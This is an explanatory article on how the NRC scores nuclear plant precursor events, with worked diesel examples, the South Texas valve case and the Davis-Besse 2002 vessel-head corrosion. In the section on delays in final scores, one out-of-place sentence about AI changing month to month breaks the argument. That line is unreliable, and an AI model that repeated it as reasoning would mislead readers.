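For an initiating event, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance of core damage given the disturbance and the failures that occurred. The analyst doesn't factor in how often such disturbances happen, because this one already has. Safeguards that worked still get their usual probability of failure, because they could have failed. When a disturbance coincides with broken equipment, the analyst should calculate both numbers, and the higher one becomes the official result.

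The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. The colors come from a separate process for scoring inspection findings, which the program often borrows from.

| CCDP or ΔCDP | Name in the ASP program | Color of an inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Not a precursor | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow |
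| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red |
| 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) or more | Significant precursor | Red |

The highest score in the program's history is 0.4, for a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the cables, and Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems. The next highest is 0.3, for a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where faulty instruments led the crew to think that a steam generator still had enough water. Three Mile Island has no score because the core was actually damaged.

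At many plants, the NRC uses a higher threshold for initiating events than the 10⁻⁶ in the table. Reactors trip fairly often, and even a routine trip carries a small chance of core damage, so the higher threshold keeps these trips off the list. To set it, the NRC calculates the plant's CCDP for two standard mishaps, a loss of normal feedwater and a loss of the condenser, assuming that the crew cannot restore what was lost. If the larger result exceeds 10⁻⁶, that result becomes the plant's threshold.

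This means an event can be excluded while a lower-scoring one counts as a precursor. On 21 March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire. The reactor tripped, and one of its safety trains lost outside power and had to run on its diesel generator. The NRC scored the event at 6×10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8×10⁻⁵ for initiating events, so it was not a precursor. The South Texas valve event was a precursor, with half the score. The list of precursors therefore leaves out some events that scored above one in a million.

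### A dead diesel for 94 days

An invented plant shows how the arithmetic works. It loses outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails on its own with probability 0.03 when needed. A shared cause disables both with probability 0.001. If both generators fail, the plant has one last backup, which fails with probability 0.02.

In normal operation, the chance that both diesels fail is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.001, or 0.0019. Core damage occurs only if outside power is lost, both diesels fail and the last backup fails. The baseline frequency of core damage is therefore 0.03 × 0.0019 × 0.02, or about 1.1×10⁻⁶ per year.

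Now suppose a test reveals that one diesel has been out of service for 94 days. During that time, the plant depended on the other diesel, so the frequency was 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.02, or 1.8×10⁻⁵ per year. This is about 1.7×10⁻⁵ per year above the baseline. Multiplying the difference by 94/365 gives a ΔCDP of about 4.3×10⁻⁶, which makes the diesel failure a precursor in the White band.

That calculation applies only if the cause of the first diesel's failure did not affect the second, and an analyst may not know whether it did. In 10,000 attempts to start both diesels, a given diesel would fail about 310 times, and both would fail about 19 times. An analyst who knows only that one diesel has failed should therefore put the chance that the other fails at 19/310, or about 0.06. If the failed part was badly made and the other diesel had the same part, the chance might be 0.2.

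| What the analyst knows about the fault | Chance that the second diesel fails | ΔCDP for 94 days | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| It affected only the first diesel | 0.03 | 4.3×10⁻⁶ | White |
| Nothing about its cause | 0.06 | 9.2×10⁻⁶ | White |
| The second diesel may well share it | 0.2 | 3.1×10⁻⁵ | Yellow |

The score rises sevenfold from the top row to the bottom one, although in both rows the first diesel was inoperable for the same 94 days and the second never failed. The increase comes entirely from the analyst's judgment about a shared cause. This is a good reason to require operators to investigate causes and analysts to publish their assumptions along with their scores.

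The result would be more than a hundred times higher if the plant had actually lost outside power during those 94 days, in a storm for example. The CCDP would be 0.03 × 0.02, or 6×10⁻⁴, an important precursor, if the second diesel was unaffected, and 0.2 × 0.02, or 4×10⁻³, a significant precursor, if it was suspect.

### Overlapping outages

The NRC uses the term "windowed events" for equipment outages that overlap, whether the cause is a failure or planned maintenance.

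Suppose workers at the invented plant took the working diesel out for five days of maintenance during the 94 days, unaware that the other had failed. For those five days, only the last backup could prevent core damage if power failed, so the core damage frequency was 0.03 × 0.02, or 6×10⁻⁴ per year. The five days contribute 8.2×10⁻⁶, about two-thirds of the total, and the other 89 contribute 4.1×10⁻⁶. The total, 1.2×10⁻⁵, is in the Yellow band.

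Real risk models complicate this because they already include some maintenance. The NRC gives 0.0148 as the usual probability that a diesel is out for testing or maintenance, or about 32 hours in three months. If one diesel was broken for three months and the other was out for 15 hours of that time, the model already covers the overlap. If one was broken for 15 days and the other was out for seven of them, the model allows for only about five hours, too few to cover the overlap. (The NRC's printed calculation gives two and a half hours because it mistakenly multiplies by seven days instead of 15, but the conclusion is the same.) In that case, the analyst splits the period in two, setting the maintenance probability to zero for the eight days when only one diesel was out and to one for the seven days when both were out. The analyst then adds the two results, which avoids counting the same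 outage twice.

Finding the overlaps is harder than scoring them. Analysts mainly search the plant's other LERs, going back a year at most, and LERs rarely cover single-train failures. They can get some of the missing information from inspection reports and conversations with NRC regional staff. An overlapping fault may also be discovered only after an analysis is complete. Analysts do not reopen the old analysis, but they look for the overlap when they evaluate the later report.

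### Reasons to stop before a full analysis

Operators filed 165 LERs in 2024, and 24 passed the screening. An ASP analyst then examined each of these more closely and often found a reason not to analyze it further.

In some cases the equipment would still have worked. At Dresden in Illinois, workers found a pocket of air in the pipe of a high-pressure cooling pump and declared the system out of service for 38 minutes. A contractor later calculated that the air would not have stopped the pump, and the operator retracted its report. In other cases the outage was short. Electronic noise shut off a similar system at Hatch in Georgia for about four hours, and the plant's license allowed outages of up to 14 days.

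A license limit is only indirect evidence of low risk, because it reflects what somebody thought acceptable when writing the license. But the shortcut gave the right result in one case that an analyst checked. A diesel generator at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland was unavailable for nine days, also under a 14-day limit, and the NRC calculated a ΔCDP of 1×10⁻⁷, a tenth of the precursor threshold.

The analyst can also use a result from the Significance Determination Process, in which the NRC scores inspection findings. That process applies when the operator has made a mistake, which the NRC calls a performance deficiency. The finding's color then becomes the official ASP result. This saves work, but it leaves many precursors with a range of risk instead of a single value, and the risk of a White finding could be anywhere within a factor of ten.

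Analysts cannot use the inspection result if the reactor tripped, if separate faults overlapped, or if inspectors found no mistake. The last exception applied to a diesel generator failure at Sequoyah in Tennessee in 2023. Inspectors had provisionally rated it above Green, but the NRC then decided that no performance deficiency had caused it. A system that scored only mistakes would have dropped the event, even though the generator was just as unavailable as if someone had been to blame. ASP analysts scored it themselves, at 1×10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5×10⁻⁶ for the other, and counted it as two precursors.

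### The South Texas valve in the plant's risk model

Inspectors had found no performance deficiency at South Texas, so the relief valve needed its own analysis. The NRC has a standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) model for each plant, which is a set of event trees like the one for the two-diesel plant but far larger. An analyst has to make the model match what happened before running it.

Hunter made several changes to the existing model. It did not separate the valve's manual operation, which had failed, from its automatic opening at high pressure, which the analysis treats as unaffected, so Hunter split the two. Hunter also revised the model so that feed and bleed requires only one of the two relief valves, because calculations of flow and temperature for the plant indicated that one would be enough. If feed and bleed had needed both, one stuck valve would have disabled it, so this setting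 probably had a large effect on the score. Hunter also gave the plant credit for other ways of releasing steam and corrected an error in the part of the model that covers room cooling.

The valve had been unusable for three years, but the NRC's handbook caps exposure time at one year. For about 36 hours of that year, the second relief valve was also out for testing and maintenance. Hunter scored those hours separately and found that they contributed about 13 percent of the risk, though they were only 0.4 percent of the year. The ΔCDP for the whole year was 5.6×10⁻⁷, a little over half the precursor threshold.

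The cap makes events easier to compare, but it leaves out the worst feature of this event, its duration. Over the full three years, at the same rate, the valve alone would have added about 1.7×10⁻⁶, enough to pass the threshold.

About half of the year's risk came from a single sequence in which a hurricane cuts off outside power, the diesel generators start, the backup feedwater fails, and the crew cannot open the valve for feed and bleed. High winds of all kinds contributed 59 percent of the risk. The NRC began to include them in its analyses of broken equipment only in 2020, so a few years earlier the same broken valve would have received less than half the score. Comparisons of scores across decades have to account for changes like this.

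Hunter also reports how uncertainty in the model's failure rates affects the result. For the hours when only one valve was out, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 3.6×10⁻⁸ to 1.5×10⁻⁶, a fortyfold spread whose upper end is above the threshold. This range does not account for accident sequences missing from the model.

### Fires and six other faults

The SPAR model for South Texas had a known gap in that it left out internal fires, which can disable feedwater and a relief valve together. Hunter took two numbers from the operator's risk assessment to fill it. Fires cause core damage at the plant at an estimated 6.3×10⁻⁷ per year, and the failure of this valve multiplies that frequency by 1.78. The increase is 0.78 × 6.3×10⁻⁷, or 4.9×10⁻⁷ over a year, which brought the total to about 1.1×10⁻⁶, barely over the threshold.

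Hunter then searched the plant's other LERs and found six events within the same year. Several involved the essential chilled water system, which cools rooms and equipment that other safety systems depend on. Together the six added about 1.4×10⁻⁶ and brought the total to roughly 2.5×10⁻⁶, which the NRC published as 3×10⁻⁶.

Two periods of chilled water trouble in November 2023 account for about 9.6×10⁻⁷ of the 1.4×10⁻⁶, and neither would have been a precursor by itself. The broken valve raised the part of their risk that the SPAR model covers by only about a tenth, so most of their contribution would have been there even if the valve had worked. The final score is therefore closer to a measure of the year's combined faults at South Texas Unit 1 than of the risk added by one loose fastener. That is sensible to measure, since the reactor ran with all of these faults, but the 5.6×10⁻⁷ is the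 better figure for comparing valves across plants.

### Credit for what the crew could have done

Broken equipment adds less risk if the crew can fix it or find a substitute. Analysts first calculate the risk assuming no recovery, then add recovery actions one at a time. If the crew of the invented plant had an even chance of starting the failed diesel generator in time, the ΔCDP would fall from 4.3×10⁻⁶ to about 2.0×10⁻⁶.

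Credit for possible operator recovery can decide whether an event counts as a precursor. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, a faulty relay tripped an emergency cooling pump during a test in September 2024. The regional analyst assumed that the fault had lasted a full year but that operators might have restarted the pump after the trip. The result was 8×10⁻⁷ per year, just below the threshold, and the NRC did not count the event as a precursor.

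The NRC asks for evidence because it is easy to make optimistic assumptions about the crew. An operator that wants credit for a substitute system must show that written procedures for it existed at the time of the event, that the crew had trained on it, and that there would have been enough time to use it. Using the system must also not interfere with other repairs. A system that the plant installed after the event does not count.

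If an assumption remains doubtful, the analyst should rerun the model with a different one and report how much the score changes. For example, when maintenance overlaps, the NRC suggests comparing the score based on the usual probability of an outage with the score based on the outage that actually occurred.

### Review by the plant

A second analyst and the branch chief check every evaluation that follows the initial screening, including those that end below the threshold. Managers of the NRC's risk analysis division also review the precursors. Since 2024, the NRC has sent every preliminary precursor analysis to the plant's operator, which has 30 days to comment. Before that, it sent only those at 10⁻⁴ or above. Operators have access to the SPAR model of their own plant, so they can rerun the calculation.

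*Transmittal of Final South Texas Project, Unit 1, Accident Sequence Precursor Report* (Byrd, 2025) describes this process for the relief valve. The NRC sent the operator its preliminary analysis on 24 January 2025. On 13 February, the operator replied that the analysis had left out a 138-kilovolt power line that could have supplied the safety equipment. The line did not count toward compliance with the plant's Technical Specifications, but it had been available, and the crew had procedures and training for it. Hunter completed the final analysis on 29 May, and the NRC sent it to the plant on 17 June. The published score was 3×10⁻⁶, the same as the preliminary figure in the April 2025 annual report.

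The process took almost six months from the day the operator filed its LER. That is fast enough to learn lessons from an event, but far too slow for an emergency response. In the first few days after an event, NRC analysts use a different procedure to make a rough estimate that helps decide how large the inspection should be.

### Ten precursors in 2024

Eight of the 24 reports that passed the screening in 2024 produced precursors. They produced nine in total because one diesel fault counted as a precursor at both Susquehanna reactors. The NRC added a tenth precursor, at Waterford, for which the operator had filed no LER.

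| Reactor | What happened | Exposure time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catawba 2 | Ventilation for a diesel's room failed | 274 days | White |
| Browns Ferry 2 | High-pressure cooling system shut itself off after a disc burst | 92 days | White |
| Susquehanna 1 | Electrical part failed in a diesel generator | 96 days | White |
| Susquehanna 2 | Same diesel as at Susquehanna 1 | 96 days | White |
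| North Anna 2 | Diesel generator lost its magnetic field in a test | 93 days | White |
| FitzPatrick | Diesel leaked lubricating oil past a failed gasket | 195 days | White |
| South Texas 2 | Reactor tripped, and two of three diesels started | Initiating event | White |
| South Texas 1 | Outside power failed and the reactor tripped | Initiating event | 4×10⁻⁶ |
| Waterford | Diesel failed during a 24-hour test | 94 days | Above Green (preliminary) |
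| South Texas 1 | Relief valve would not open | 1 year (capped) | 3×10⁻⁶ (preliminary) |

In all eight cases without an initiating event, the fault lasted at least three months. Long durations are expected among high-scoring faults, since the score grows in proportion to time. Still, the pattern suggests that finding hidden faults sooner would remove more risk than finding them more often. For example, a diesel generator that fails every year but is repaired within a week adds less risk than one that fails once and stays out of service for three months.

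The Waterford diesel failure shows the risk of relying on reports alone. Its exposure time was 94 days, the same as in the invented example, and it would have been missing from the year's results if the program had considered only LERs. The program included it because inspectors had made a finding about it. The problem turned out not to be serious. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) notes that Waterford resolved issues of low safety significance during 2025 and returned to the NRC's least supervised category. But an analyst can't tell in advance whether an unreported failure will be minor.

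### A decade of counts

From 2015 to 2024, the program identified 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period in its history. Only two were important precursors, with scores of 10⁻⁴ or more, and both began with a loss of outside power. Those two accounted for about 65 percent of the decade's total risk from precursors.

A count of precursors is therefore a poor measure of risk. A year with ten White findings looks worse than a year with one important precursor, but may have been much safer. To correct for this, the NRC also publishes an index that adds up the risk from all precursors and spreads the risk from long-lasting faults over the time they existed. However, a single short but serious event can dominate the index for years.

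The NRC found no statistically significant trend over the decade in the index or in the rate of all precursors. Of the nine groups of precursors it tested, only those at boiling-water reactors decreased significantly, and that decrease only just met the usual standard. One such result among nine tests would not be surprising even if nothing had changed.

The NRC concludes from the absence of rising trends that its oversight and the operators' own risk management remain effective. The data are too sparse to support this, because with about seven precursors a year, a moderate rise in the true rate could easily go undetected. In an earlier annual report, the NRC cited falling ten-year trends in both precursors and total risk as evidence that oversight remained effective. Since it drew the same conclusion from falling and flat trends, the conclusion does not depend much on the trends.

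Diesel generators deserve more attention than the trend tests suggest. They accounted for 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the record set in 1990–1992, and six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved a diesel or its supporting equipment. Some failures are inevitable, since the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) counts 234 emergency diesels at 94 US plants. The trend over the full decade is not significant, but a ten-year test would be slow to detect such a recent cluster.

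The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026. On the same day, the Federal Register (2026) carried a notice that no event at a commercial nuclear plant had met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence in fiscal year 2025. Any precursor that scores 10⁻³ or more meets those criteria, so the year apparently had no significant precursors, though the notice does not cover smaller ones. According to the American Nuclear Society, the NRC placed five reactors under added oversight after its 2025 assessments, all at the mildest level. One was Hope Creek in New Jersey, whose operator had failed to properly identify and correct a water leak into the lubricating oil of an emergency diesel generator.

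## Testing the method: Davis-Besse in 2002 and the statistical record

On 5 March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, were repairing a cracked tube on top of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped to one side. About six and a half inches of steel should have held it upright, but acid from leaking coolant had dissolved the steel beside it, leaving a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head, the reactor's 80-ton lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained beneath the cavity. The lining was not designed to withstand the reactor's pressure and had begun to bulge and crack, but it held, and there was no release.

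GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the audit office of Congress, called the Davis-Besse case the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC eventually scored it at 6×10⁻³, and no US event since 1985 has scored higher. The case is a hard test of the reporting rule and the ASP program because the fault grew undetected for years. Whether the program's scores are right on average is a separate statistical question.

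### Six years of signs

Control rods enter the Davis-Besse reactor through metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the vessel head. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that can crack with age. A cracked nozzle leaks coolant, which contains boric acid to help control the chain reaction. Usually the water boils away and leaves dry crystals, which do little harm. If the acid stays wet, it can corrode carbon steel at about four inches a year.

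The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed in September 2002, concluded that the plant could have identified the leaking nozzles as early as 1996. During that year's refueling shutdown, engineers using a camera through small openings could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the head, and they saw rust-colored deposits near one nozzle. In 1998, a higher share of the deposits were red or brown. On the videotape from 2000, the inspectors sound astonished and talk about "mountains" of boron. A crew then washed the head with heated water but left deposits near the center, and recorded the job as "performed without deviations".

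In 1990, engineers at the operator, FirstEnergy, proposed cutting larger access openings, which would have given a better view. The company dropped the idea in 1992, took it up again in 1994, and then deferred it at least 11 times.

Other signs appeared elsewhere in the containment building.

| Sign | Earlier level | Level from 1998 | What the plant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaking from an unidentified source | 0.06 gallons per minute or less | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | Fixed a relief valve and accepted the rest |
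| Boric acid on the air coolers | Coolers seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings from late 1998 to May 2001 | Made cleaning a routine job |
| Clogged filters on the radiation monitors | Filters lasted about a month | Monitors out of action hundreds of times by 2002 | Moved the sampling points and added air filters |
| Rust particles in those filters | None noted | Present in 1999 | Asked the NRC to relax the limits on the monitors |

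For a while, each sign had an innocent explanation. The leaking relief valve, for instance, accounted for much of the lost coolant, but the leak rate stayed at roughly three times its old level after the repair. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that FirstEnergy later acknowledged the problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised".

The plant had already had a smaller accident of the same kind. In 1998, leaking coolant corroded the nuts on a valve that sprays water into the pressurizer. One nut lost 30 percent of its metal, another lost 93 percent, and a third dissolved. In May 2001, ten months before workers found the cavity, a Davis-Besse engineer described the lessons at an industry workshop, including the failure to recognize that red or brown deposits meant major corrosion.

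FirstEnergy's internal report, *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002), attributed the damage to inadequate inspection of the head. That is true but incomplete, because the NRC task force found reasons why the inspections were inadequate. The plant's engineering budget had fallen by almost 60 percent in real terms between 1991 and 2001, and in 2000 the equipment for washing the head was removed after one day so that the head could go back on the reactor on schedule.

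### Why no report came sooner

The cavity was clearly reportable as serious damage to a safety barrier, and FirstEnergy filed an LER on it in April 2002. The most likely explanation for the lack of an earlier report is that none of the earlier signs met a reporting criterion, at least as the plant's staff understood them.

The plant's license allowed no leakage through the reactor coolant boundary and required a shutdown within 36 hours if anyone found some, but this rule applied only once somebody knew where the water was coming from. The limit for leakage from an unidentified source was one gallon per minute, and a leak rate that had tripled was still well below it. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked at 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of that limit.

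The clogged monitors came closer to triggering a report. Under the original license, the plant had to start shutting down within hours if both sets of leak-detecting radiation monitors were out of service, which had happened at least twice. FirstEnergy asked the NRC to relax this requirement, and the NRC did so in November 1999. The task force suspected that the plant had broken the original limits on two days that autumn because of an alarm that could not sound twice. The plant would have had to report a breach it recognized, as a condition its license prohibited, but nobody seems to have recognized this one.

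The deposits on the head could have led to a report only if someone had investigated what was beneath them. An engineer opened an internal report on them in 1996. The plant closed it nearly three years later, partly because it assumed that dry acid on a hot surface was harmless. A plant that doesn't finish an evaluation may never have anything to report, and the NRC's 2024 guidance doesn't fix that weakness.

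More reports would probably not have been enough, though. The valve corrosion of 1998 led to an LER and an NRC violation, and the plant still missed the larger problem. The reports already on file also contained a warning that nobody had picked out. When the task force sorted them, it counted 15 documents on leaks from control rod drives. Nine came from reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, Davis-Besse's manufacturer, though those reactors made up less than a tenth of the sample. Because each leak was small, a program that scored events one at a time would have been unlikely to flag them, even though the overall pattern was strong.

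The record also lacked two important cases of vessel head corrosion, which the task force had to add to its database because neither had produced an LER. These were most likely the 1987 cases at Turkey Point and Salem, which the NRC had described in notices to the industry. None of the nozzle leaks that operators did report had caused serious corrosion, so anyone who relied on the LERs would have had some reason to feel reassured.

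The NRC once had an office whose job was to find such patterns, but closed it in 1999 to gain efficiency and moved the ASP program to its research office. According to the NRC, the Commission told the research staff not to "expend scarce resources on those operational incidents that are not risk significant". This instruction is reasonable for a scoring program, but nobody can judge whether a small leak is significant without knowing what it is corroding.

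GAO found that NRC inspection reports also stopped mentioning the leakage, acid and rust. Inspectors had written about them in 1999, but from 2000 their reports could cover only issues of more than minor significance. The NRC's Inspector General found in 2003 that senior regional managers were largely unaware of the repeated reports of boric acid. Throughout this period, the NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer and therefore carried out fewer inspections at the plant.

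### A risk estimate before the shutdown

The NRC came close to forcing an inspection of Davis-Besse in 2001. That spring, operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found cracks running around several nozzles. These were more dangerous than cracks along a nozzle's length because they could make the nozzle break off. In August, the agency asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency and the company agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002 instead.

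All six of the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The NRC still thought it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, and the only way to get proof was to shut the plant down and inspect it. It let the plant keep running, relying partly on a risk estimate. The estimate was already above the level of risk that the NRC generally accepted, and GAO's consultants found that it was too low. They also found that the NRC staff had done no uncertainty analysis, which they thought would have shown a range so wide that the estimate was of questionable value.

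The number of cracked nozzles and the extent of the cracking found in the inspection were consistent with NRC staff's calculations, but the greater danger came from corrosion. The NRC and the industry had considered corrosion in 1993 and judged that someone would probably notice the leak before the corrosion got far.

### Three faults in one score

While the plant was shut down, FirstEnergy found two more faults. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) assessed them together with the damaged head because all three had existed at the same time for at least a year and would have mattered in the same accident.

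If the lining had burst, coolant would have poured out of the reactor and collected at the bottom of the containment. Emergency pumps first inject water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, they draw from the emergency sump, a pit in the containment floor, and recirculate the water through the reactor. In September 2002, the operator concluded that loose paint and other debris could have blocked the sump's screen. In October, it found that the bearings in the high-pressure injection pumps would have failed if the recirculated water contained even a little fibrous debris. This design flaw and the unsuitable paint dated from the plant's construction.

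Analysts estimated how often the damaged plant's coolant boundary would break, how often debris would then leave the pumps with less suction pressure than required, and how often pumps in that state would stop running. Multiplying these published estimates gives most of the score.

| Size of break | Normal chance per year | Chance with the damaged head | Sump problem | Pumps can't keep running | Product |
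|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.000005 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0048 |
| Medium | 0.00004 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Small | 0.0005 | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |

These products add up to about 5×10⁻³, and large breaks account for nearly all of that sum. The rest of the 6×10⁻³ comes from other sequences, including medium breaks in which the crew fails to cool the plant down and the high-pressure pumps then fail.

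The case is a good argument for scoring faults together. The NRC's separate process for inspection findings scores one mistake at a time, and it rated the head Red (10⁻⁴ or more), the sump Yellow and the pumps White. With a sound vessel, a blocked sump adds little risk because the plant will hardly ever need the sump. The damaged head made a break about 400 times as likely, so the blocked sump added far more risk.

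The inputs were much less certain than the table suggests. To estimate the chance of a break, the NRC asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year before its discovery and how long ago the flaw had started. Analysts then simulated many possible rates of growth and counted how often the lining failed. For the sump probabilities, they took geometric means of ranges they thought reasonable. Neither method produced a proper uncertainty distribution, so the analysts changed the assumptions one after another. Changing only the sump assumptions gave scores from the middle of the 10⁻³ range to the high end of the 10⁻² range. Any of these scores would have made the event a significant precursor, but its actual probability is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

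### Almost three years to a final score

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded without waiting for a score. It sent an inspection team on 12 March 2002, a week after workers found the cavity, and the next day set out what FirstEnergy would have to do before a restart. In May 2004, GAO reported that the NRC had not yet completed even a preliminary analysis, which it expected to do that summer. The final analysis is dated 31 January 2005, almost 35 months after the discovery, and the NRC lists it under 14 March in its correspondence on the plant.

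By then, most of a year had passed since the NRC approved Davis-Besse's restart in March 2004. FirstEnergy had replaced the vessel head and the plant's management, at a total cost of about $640 million, including replacement power. The final score therefore had no influence on either the 2001 or the 2004 decision to let the plant run.

Some of the delay is excusable. The third fault turned up only in October 2002, and nobody had a ready-made model of how acid corrodes a vessel head. The NRC reports that its analyses have become much faster in recent years, and scoring the South Texas valve took less than six months. But the valve was a familiar kind of fault in an existing model. The most serious events are often unfamiliar, so they are likely to take the longest to score. AI changes from month to month, so a score that arrived after three years would mostly be of historical interest.

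### Adding the scores together

The obvious way to estimate an accident rate from precursor scores is to add the scores and divide by the years of reactor operation. If a thousand events each had a one in a thousand chance of ending in core damage, the expected number of accidents among them is one. The NRC's annual index uses a similar sum.

However, the sum can count the same danger several times. Suppose that every plant has a disturbance once in ten years, that the first safeguard against it fails one time in 100, and that the second fails one time in 50. Core damage requires the disturbance and both failures, so its true frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 2×10⁻⁵ per year. The expected number of accidents in 10,000 reactor-years (a hundred reactors running for a century) is therefore 0.2. Suppose also that the safeguards fail because of hidden faults, which put the first out of service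 1 percent of the time and the second 2 percent.

| What operators report in 10,000 reactor-years | Amount | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance, first safeguard works | 990 events | 0.0002 each | 0.198 |
| Disturbance, first safeguard fails, second works | 9.8 events | 0.02 each | 0.196 |
| First safeguard out of service, no disturbance | 100 years | 0.00198 per year | 0.198 |
| Second safeguard out of service, no disturbance | 200 years | 0.00098 per year | 0.196 |

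Each row comes to about 0.2, which is the right answer, but the rows add up to 0.79, about four times too many. Each row estimates the same accident from a different starting point, so adding them counts that accident repeatedly. More safeguards would add starting points and make the error larger.

In practice, other errors have the opposite effect. The NRC drops routine disturbances at many plants, which would remove most of the first row, and operators seldom have to report a single failed train, which would remove much of the last two rows. The total might therefore be close to the truth, but only by luck, and an analyst couldn't tell from it how much the errors had canceled out.

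A subtler kind of double counting can occur when the same data are used twice. The Idaho National Laboratory screens LERs for the ASP program as part of a larger review that also supports NRC studies of how often disturbances occur and systems fail. If a power failure raises a risk model's estimate of how often power fails, and an analyst then adds that failure's ASP score to the model's result, the analyst has counted the event twice.

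### What Bayesian methods change

A Bayesian analyst starts with a provisional estimate of each quantity in the model, gives it a weight, and updates it as evidence arrives. The analyst uses each observation only once, to update the quantity it directly concerns. If the first safeguard fails a test, for example, the analyst updates the estimate for that safeguard and uses the model to recalculate the risk of core damage.

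The first safeguard in the example has a failure rate of 1 percent. An analyst might treat that figure as equivalent to half a failure in 50 tests. If operators then report three failures in 100 new tests, the updated estimate is 3.5 failures in 150 tests, or 2.3 percent. The estimated frequency of core damage more than doubles, from 2×10⁻⁵ to 4.7×10⁻⁵ per year, without any accident having occurred.

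The best statistical case for collecting precursors is that analysts learn much less by waiting for accidents. Suppose an analyst starts with the original estimate of 2×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and weights it as if it came from observing half an accident in 25,000 reactor-years. The analyst then observes 3,900 reactor-years without core damage, about what US plants accumulated between mid-1985 and mid-2024. The estimate falls only to 1.7×10⁻⁵.

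The method also makes it easier to state how uncertain the result is, and to use evidence from similar plants when one plant has too few tests. It doesn't correct a model with a missing branch. If both safeguards depend on the same water tank and the analyst has treated them as independent, the updated number will still be wrong, even though it is more precise.

### Too few accidents to check against

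One could test the scores like weather forecasts, by comparing the stated probabilities with what happened. The NRC lists seven events from June 1985 onward that scored 10⁻³ or more.

| Date | Reactor | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Davis-Besse | Crew cut off emergency feedwater by mistake and a relief valve stuck open | 1×10⁻² |
| June 1986 | Catawba 1 | Weld broke and coolant leaked | 3×10⁻³ |
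| December 1986 | Turkey Point 3 | Control rods failed to insert automatically and a relief valve stuck open | 1×10⁻³ |
| April 1991 | Shearon Harris | Damaged valves and drain lines would have diverted emergency cooling water | 6×10⁻³ |
| September 1994 | Wolf Creek | Crew error drained 9,200 gallons of coolant into a storage tank | 3×10⁻³ |
| February 1996 | Catawba 2 | Outside power failed while one diesel generator was down for maintenance | 2×10⁻³ |
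| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Corroded vessel head, sump and pump faults | 6×10⁻³ |

The scores add up to 0.031, which implies about a 3 percent chance of an accident among the seven. None happened, which is consistent with the scores but would also be consistent with much less accurate ones. If every score were thirty times too low, the chance of no accident would still have been more than one in three. If the scores were all far too high, no accident would also have been the expected result.

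The same problem affects the overall rate. These seven events contribute about 8×10⁻⁶ per reactor-year (0.031 divided by 3,900 reactor-years). No accidents occurred in that time, so the usual 95 percent upper limit on the true frequency is three divided by 3,900, or about 8×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The accident record is therefore consistent with a rate nearly a hundred times higher than the one the seven scores imply.

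Scores from the 1970s are a weak test of the method, although some were large enough to compare with the number of accidents. The Browns Ferry fire scored 0.4 and the Rancho Seco instrument failure 0.3, which together imply 0.7 expected accidents, and the decade had one, at Three Mile Island. But the NRC started the program after that accident, so the analysts already knew the outcome. One accident is also too little data for a strong test.

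A defender of the program can fairly reply that the parts of a score can be tested even if the whole cannot. Engineers can count how often diesel generators start, and FirstEnergy's tests, overseen by the NRC, confirmed that debris would destroy the high-pressure pumps. The unusual parts are the hardest to test, such as the growth of a cavity that nobody watched.

### Accident paths missing from the model

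Analysts can score an event only by using the accident paths included in their model. Before 2002, the NRC's standard model of Davis-Besse put the chance of a large break at five in a million per year. That figure was for a plant with an intact vessel head, and nothing in the model would have changed it as acid corroded the steel.

The model's treatment of the sump was worse. It used a failure probability of 5×10⁻⁵ for every sequence, a value carried over from older risk assessments. Research for a separate NRC review of sumps put the chance of trouble after a large pipe break at 0.6, even without Davis-Besse's loose paint. If the pumps could keep running anyway one time in five, as the NRC assumed, the chance of losing them was nearly one in two. The old number was too low by a factor of about 10,000 for that kind of accident. (For a break in the vessel head, which would have shaken loose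 less debris, the same research gave 0.01 to 0.1.)

An error of this size in one number makes it hard to trust the model's absolute results. But the program proved useful here, because the analysts replaced the number as a result of scoring the event. They modeled sump failure separately for each size of break, and added a path in which a pressure surge bursts the weakened lining. The NRC lists such feedback among the program's aims, and cites common-cause failures, missing support systems and operators' recovery actions as examples of what it has improved.

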